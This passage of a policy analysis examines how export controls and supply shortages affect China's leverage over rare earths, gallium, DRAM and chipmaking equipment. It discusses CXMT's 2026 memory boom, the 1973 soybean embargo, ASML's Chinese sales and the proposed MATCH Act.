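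But the record since 2010 suggests that a country can use this kind of leverage more than once. China used rare earths to pressure Japan that year, which showed other countries the risk of depending on it. Fifteen years later, China still refined more than 90% of the world's supply, and it used that dependence to stop car factories on three continents. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold*, a 2026 article from the website Mining.com, reports that China still supplies 70% of American rare earth imports. Gallium prices outside China reached their record almost three years after the first controls.

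Camba also claims that a rare earth ban hurts Chinese manufacturers by raising domestic prices. He cites a 40% jump in one Chinese benchmark in August 2025, after a disruption to shipments. Gallium doesn't fit that pattern, since its price stayed steady inside China while more than tripling elsewhere. Hoarding can raise domestic prices for a while, but a ban should normally lower them by keeping more supply at home.

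Whether export restrictions erode China's leverage seems to depend on how long buyers stay worried. After 2010 many buyers went back to Chinese suppliers, which were cheaper, and the alternatives that survived were mostly those with government money or committed customers. Metlen says European companies are still reluctant to sign long-term contracts for its gallium. If they are counting on China to reopen its exports, a well-timed export licence could preserve more of China's leverage than another ban.

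Suspending a control doesn't fully preserve that leverage, however. Washington made $4 billion of rare earth deals during the truce, when the October 2025 measures were not in force. Two-month extensions maintain the threat in trade talks, but they also give American and European buyers a reason to want another supplier.

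## How shortages and gluts change who controls supply

Buyers look for other suppliers when they can't get enough of a product, just as they do when they fear losing access to a mineral. A shortage also raises prices, which gives those suppliers the money to expand. The allied share of supply can therefore fall during a shortage even if no government changes its rules. Gluts also change the allied share, sometimes raising it.

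### The memory boom and CXMT

CXMT, China's main producer of DRAM, lost 5.3 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. It expects a profit of 131 billion to 132.5 billion yuan (nearly $20 billion) for the same months of 2026. *CXMT eyes nearly US$20 billion profit* (Li, 2026) attributes this profit to shortages and higher prices. CXMT also raised up to 66.6 billion yuan by listing its shares in July, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (곽, 2026). Its expected nine-month profit is about twice that amount.

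Most of CXMT's revenue growth came from the growth of the DRAM market rather than from winning customers. 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, reports estimates by the research firm Counterpoint that world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while the volume shipped grew only about 4% in the quarter. At a constant market share, CXMT's revenue would have risen to 4.7 times its level a year earlier. It rose to 7.1 times that level because CXMT's share grew from 5% to 9%. By the logarithmic measure described earlier, this gain in share would reduce the allies' power over a small country that buys DRAM by about a fifth.

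CXMT's share had been 10% in the second quarter, and Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more of the newest HBM. But CXMT is still expanding. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, told investors in November that its three factories were producing more at a lower unit cost, and that it had signed long-term supply agreements with several large customers (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Those agreements should help CXMT keep its new factories busy after the shortage ends.

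YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, has also benefited. Downing describes 2026 as a record year for both companies, and YMTC is preparing its own share offering. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, expects both to gain market share unless governments intervene, because the established makers have turned to memory for AI.

### American customers for Chinese memory

DRAM prices roughly quadrupled between autumn 2025 and August 2026, according to *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter, 2026). By then, Apple, Dell and HP were evaluating CXMT's chips. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reports that HP, Asus and Acer had already begun shipping small numbers of them in a few laptops sold outside the United States.

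CXMT and YMTC are both on a Pentagon list of firms it links to China's military, and YMTC is also on the Entity List. Neither listing forbids a private American company from buying their chips, but a later sanction could leave the buyer unable to make products that depend on them. Apple has asked the US government for assurances that it won't sanction CXMT. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* describes a proposed compromise in which American companies would use Chinese memory only in products they sell in China. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron oppose letting Chinese suppliers in.

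*Should the US Buy from CXMT?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, supports that compromise. It mainly argues that buying from CXMT would give American companies bargaining power more than chips, because Chinese customers such as Xiaomi, Lenovo and Alibaba already take everything CXMT makes. A computer maker that could credibly threaten to switch to CXMT might get a better price from Samsung. ChinaTalk guesses that this would reduce coming price increases by 5% to 15%.

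Critics reply that American orders would pay for China's HBM programme, and that Apple's engineers would help CXMT improve its manufacturing. The point about engineers is stronger for now. While CXMT is sold out, an American order adds little to its income, because CXMT could sell the same chips to someone else at a similar price. American customers will be worth much more to CXMT when the shortage ends and it needs buyers for its new factories' output.

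By then, computer makers may also be reluctant to drop CXMT, because they have to test and approve each supplier's memory. A company that has already done this for CXMT has a reason to oppose sanctions against it. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) describes a choice between short-term needs and longer-term considerations. The short-term need should fade around 2028, when ChinaTalk expects new factories elsewhere to relieve the shortage, but the commercial ties could last longer. Kong Tuan Yuen, a researcher in Singapore cited by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), expects most global companies to keep CXMT as a secondary source, which would limit their dependence without ending it.

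### The soybean embargo of 1973

A government can speed up this process by restricting exports during a shortage. In June 1973 soybeans cost more than three times as much as a year earlier, and American livestock farmers couldn't afford feed. On June 27 the Nixon administration banned soybean exports. Within a week it replaced the ban with licences for half the soybeans exporters had already contracted to sell. It ended the restrictions that autumn.

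Japan bought about nine tenths of its soybeans from the United States. The embargo wasn't aimed at Japan, and Japan lost little in the end, but its government concluded that it needed another supplier. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka visited Brazil in 1974. From 1979 to 2001, the two countries ran a joint programme that lent money to farmers and helped turn Brazil's savannah into cropland. Brazil now grows more soybeans than the United States. During the 2025 trade dispute, China bought almost no American soybeans for several months and relied mainly on Brazilian ones.

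A few months of export limits explain only part of this. Brazil's harvest had already more than tripled between 1970 and 1973, and high prices and Brazilian research on varieties suited to the tropics probably mattered more than Japanese loans. But the embargo gave Japan, a large and reliable customer, a reason to fund a competitor, and the United States got no foreign policy concession in return. Supply conditions on chip exports carry a similar risk if they cover friendly countries, which is one argument for the exemptions in the GAIN AI Act.

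### Outside suppliers with full order books

A shortage helps producers outside the export controls grow, but they cannot replace the targeted country's lost supply until their new factories open. In 1980, when grain was plentiful, Argentina could replace much of the grain that the United States withheld from the Soviet Union. The Chinese memory maker CXMT could not replace withheld imports of ordinary memory for Chinese buyers today, because it has no spare output and few foreign customers whose orders it could divert.

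The allies have not banned sales of ordinary DRAM to China, but the effect of such a ban would change over time. Suppose China wants 25% of the world's current DRAM output and Chinese factories make 9%.

| Time of the ban | Chinese demand | Chinese output | Demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the shortage** | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| **After Chinese output doubles** | 25 | 18 | 72% |
| **In a later slump** | 20 | 18 | 90% |

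The ban would do the most harm during the shortage, but high prices at that time would also fund the factories that later weakened the ban. A government that waited until the slump to impose it would therefore have little left to withhold.

The shortage is already hurting other Chinese companies. ChinaTalk reports that SMIC has seen weak orders because some customers doubt they can get enough memory to finish their products, so they don't order the processors either. This is happening even though the allies still sell ordinary memory to China.

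The end of a shortage in ordinary DRAM could also give CXMT a commercial reason to move wafers to HBM. CXMT can make either product on much of the same equipment, and ordinary DRAM now earns more per wafer because its price is so high. ChinaTalk estimates that HBM becomes more profitable at a yield of about 60%, well above what CXMT achieves. If DRAM prices fell by a third while HBM prices stayed the same, the break-even yield would fall to about 40%, ignoring differences in cost.

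High DRAM prices help China's HBM supply by giving CXMT money for research and factories, but they also hurt it by making it expensive for CXMT to use those factories for HBM. The second effect is probably weaker than prices alone would suggest, because the Chinese government wants HBM and CXMT can't ignore that. ChinaTalk suggests that CXMT might devote 15% of its capacity to HBM instead of 20%, but would not abandon it.

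### What it costs to refuse a customer

A supplier that refuses an order can replace it only while other customers are waiting. If a $50 million machine costs $30 million to build and nobody else wants it, a toolmaker that refuses a Chinese order for it gives up $20 million in profit.

ASML's sales fit this reasoning. ASML says it filled fewer than half of its Chinese customers' orders in 2021 and 2022, when chipmakers everywhere wanted more machines than it could build. When demand elsewhere weakened and other customers postponed deliveries, ASML worked through its Chinese backlog. China's share of its revenue rose from 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. ASML expects that share to be about 20% in 2026, now that chipmakers elsewhere are again ordering heavily for AI. Tokyo Electron's Chinese sales followed a similar path and made up nearly half of its revenue in mid-2024.

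Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling ahead of new export controls. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) attributes a 64.8% rise in ASML's sales to China to this stockpiling. But ASML could meet that demand only because customers elsewhere were buying less, which helped China acquire many of the machines it now uses to make advanced chips.

Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025, even though it could sell every accelerator it made and so had little short-term financial reason to fight the bill. It was presumably worried about permanently losing Chinese developers to Huawei, which American orders couldn't offset. Faisal reports that at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Senator Banks told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million on that campaign, and complained that it now claimed to support the measure. By then Nvidia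 was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, so it had less Chinese business to protect.

A shortage removes only part of a company's reason to oppose a control. It makes the lost sales easier to replace, but the company may still care about its future position in the target's market. When the shortage ends, both the lost sales and that future position are reasons to oppose the control.

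Companies that have already lost access to China, by contrast, gain when their competitors lose it too, though Applied Materials would presumably prefer to sell there itself. American toolmakers can't service machines in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says this work brings in as much as 25% of some allied companies' income. Senator Pete Ricketts, in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, complains that the present arrangement "puts American companies last".

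### Machines that money can't buy

CXMT's profit for nine months would pay for roughly one new memory factory at the $20 billion that ChinaTalk gives as a typical price. It would not buy the best machines to put inside, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners that only ASML makes. The Dutch government licensed one sale to a Chinese customer in 2018, but under US pressure it let the licence lapse the next year, and ASML never delivered the machine. For an outside producer,

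new capacity = the smaller of money ÷ cost per unit of capacity, and machines available ÷ machines needed per unit.

A shortage gives a chipmaker more money to expand, but equipment controls limit how many machines it can buy. If it can afford capacity for 60,000 wafers a month but can get machines for only 10,000, doubling its profits adds no capacity.

Control of equipment can keep a later stage of production concentrated long after a shortage of its products has ended. ChinaTalk estimates that CXMT's DRAM is at least three generations behind the leading makers', and doesn't expect China to have its own EUV scanners before 2030. CXMT can make a great deal of ordinary memory without EUV, so high prices have helped it expand there, but money helps much less with the most advanced memory and processors.

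The United States has not substantially updated its controls on chip-making equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and the Dutch and Japanese governments still decide most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron may do in China. The MATCH Act, which senators and representatives introduced in April 2026, would change that.

| Activity | Rules in early December 2026 | Senate bill as introduced |
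|---|---|---|
| **Selling EUV scanners to China** | ASML needs a Dutch licence and has none | Refusal required |
| **Selling immersion scanners to China** | ASML needs a Dutch licence | Refusal required, except for existing foreign-owned factories |
| **Servicing of advanced Chinese factories by US firms** | Barred | Barred |
| **Servicing of the same factories by ASML and Tokyo Electron** | Allowed | Licence needed, with a policy of refusal |

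Immersion scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are a generation older than EUV. SMIC makes its most advanced processors with them.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. If allies didn't adopt the rules in time, the Commerce Department would impose the controls itself by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain any American parts or depend on American technology. The restrictions would cover all factories belonging to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong, as well as Chinese toolmakers.

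The bill's test for which machines to control is very close to the idea of outside supply. Officials would ask whether China and other countries of concern make enough comparable machines to meet 75% of their own demand. If Chinese chipmakers needed 400 etching machines a year, for example, Chinese production of 300 would meet that threshold. "Comparable" means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be willing to choose the Chinese machine over the market leader's. The test does not depend on whether the machine is scarce worldwide.

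Some machines would be controlled whatever the answer, including all immersion scanners and the tools that make HBM's vertical connections. The allies could therefore still slow the growth of Chinese HBM production even if they could no longer count on an HBM shortage. However, the bill's test is what China produces on the day the bill becomes law, so under a literal reading, a machine could stay on the list even after Chinese companies had learned to make it. The control would then reduce allied toolmakers' sales without denying China anything.

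#### Will Congress pass it?

Senate and House leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, and Faisal reports that negotiators softened the servicing rules so that companies like ASML would need US permission instead of facing an outright ban. The effect of this change depends on how often officials would grant permission. On December 8, when Congress had not yet passed the bill, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered it too broad and thought it might be delayed until the next year.

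The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned two days of talks in Washington that week to stop the bill. His government had told Politico in November that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner also objected to unilateral controls.

The MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). J.P. Morgan estimates that the bill would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, 葉 (2026) reports in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. If China would otherwise still provide a fifth of ASML's revenue, the loss would equal about half of the company's Chinese business. The Dutch government would probably object even if ASML had many other customers waiting, since it also objects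 on principle to American control over Dutch exports. But the lost sales would be much harder to accept if demand for machines slumped.

The United States has failed before to force export controls on reluctant allies. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and the administration withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act would fare better because the Netherlands and Japan have negotiated over these controls for years and don't depend on the sales for their energy security, whereas Europe thought it needed the pipeline for its own.

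#### Would ending service stop Chinese factories?

FDD Action (2026) argues that immersion scanners need constant attention from their makers' engineers, so ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ChinaTalk mentions some experts who think the machines would stop working within a year.

ChinaTalk itself is more doubtful. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, who could join the chipmakers or local contractors. Parts would be a bigger problem, because each scanner uses up lasers from a few specialised companies. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply some of these, and unauthorised dealers sell copies of other parts. For etching and deposition, Chinese machines are already close to good enough for advanced chips. A complete withdrawal of parts and service would do the most damage in lithography.

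The servicing proposal shows how a control differs from a shortage, because it would apply to machines that China already owns. A glut of new scanners would not change its effect. A ban on sales alone would not affect the hundreds of machines that Chinese factories bought while ASML's other customers were postponing their orders.

### Do controls create their own substitutes?

Ansgar Baums argues in the Stimson Center article that export controls destroy the dependence they exploit. China's efforts to build a semiconductor industry had produced poor results for years because Chinese companies could buy better and cheaper products abroad and saw no reason to help weak local suppliers. The controls took that choice away, so Chinese toolmakers and chip designers suddenly had customers who needed them, and Huawei began sending engineers to help suppliers improve.

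Baums gives the example of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, for which Huawei replaced Qualcomm's processors with its own. He says Qualcomm would lose sales of 60 million chipsets in 2024 as a result. He also points to companies that adjust their products to the rules, as Nvidia did when it designed slower accelerators for China.

The usual reply is that China wanted to replace foreign chips anyway, and Baums provides much of the evidence. Chinese strategy papers warned about dependence on foreign semiconductors in 2009. The government set up an investment fund in 2014 that raised about $20 billion, and added $32 billion in 2019, three years before the broad controls on AI chips. Baums also expects China to keep trying to replace foreign chips even if the United States lifts the controls.

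Russia's preparations for financial sanctions are another example. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94% to 84% before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. But Russia began preparing only after the 2014 sanctions, so this case also supports Baums. A target may want independence even when it faces no controls, and work harder for it once controls begin.

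A government can pay for a factory, but engineers improve a product mainly by making it for customers who use it and report problems. CXMT's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is two generations behind, and nobody outside China would want it. But Huawei can't legally buy Samsung's HBM, so CXMT has a captive customer.

The boom in ordinary memory is much weaker evidence that controls speed up substitution. Chinese companies can still buy DRAM from South Korea, and CXMT earned its profits because of a worldwide shortage. Lithography doesn't fit well either, since years without EUV scanners have created a desperate customer but no Chinese machine in mass production. Controls seem to speed up substitution most where the technology is within reach and suppliers had mainly lacked a guaranteed buyer.

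Whether faster Chinese replacement of an input defeats the purpose of a control depends on what the government wants from it. Suppose China would take 15 years to replace the input without a control and 10 years with one. A government that aims to deny China the input gets 10 years of denial, and may think that worthwhile if those years matter most for AI. A government that wants to keep the input as a bargaining tool loses the last five years of Chinese dependence, and gets nothing in return unless it wins concessions before China replaces the input. Nobody has measured either replacement time, so counting Chinese breakthroughs since 2022 can't settle the argument.

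### What the end of a shortage does to a control

For a target under an export control, the end of a shortage matters only if it changes how much the target can obtain:

change in the target's supply = new outside output + outside output that other buyers give up + additional leaks and licences.

In the invented cases below, the target wants 26 units and gets 8 from outside producers during the shortage.

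| How the shortage ends | New outside output | Given up by other buyers | Leaks and licences | Target's supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Allies expand, and the target already buys all outside output** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Allies expand, and other buyers leave outside producers** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| **Outside producers expand** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| **Demand falls, and allied firms win licences** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
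| **Low prices close outside factories** | −4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first row is closest to HBM and advanced packaging, where Chinese buyers already take what Chinese factories make, so the control keeps its full effect. In the second row, new capacity can weaken the control even if allied firms built all of it, because their output can draw other customers away from an outside producer, which can then sell the freed supply to the target.

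Ordinary memory is moving towards the third row, and whether HBM follows will depend largely on equipment controls. The fourth row depends on whether governments give in to pressure from allied companies with unsold stock.

A control becomes stronger in the last row, where low prices push producers out. This has happened in both gallium and memory. Plentiful Chinese gallium helped drive most other producers out of that market. In memory, Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, both after prices collapsed. Micron bought Elpida, and those failures are part of the reason three companies dominate DRAM and HBM today.

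A new glut could in principle drive CXMT, China's largest memory maker, out of business too. The company was still losing money in 2025, but its profit from the first nine months of 2026 would cover more than 18 years of losses at the 2025 rate. CXMT will spend much of that profit on factories, and a severe slump could produce far larger losses. Even so, the shortage has made CXMT much more likely to survive the next glut.
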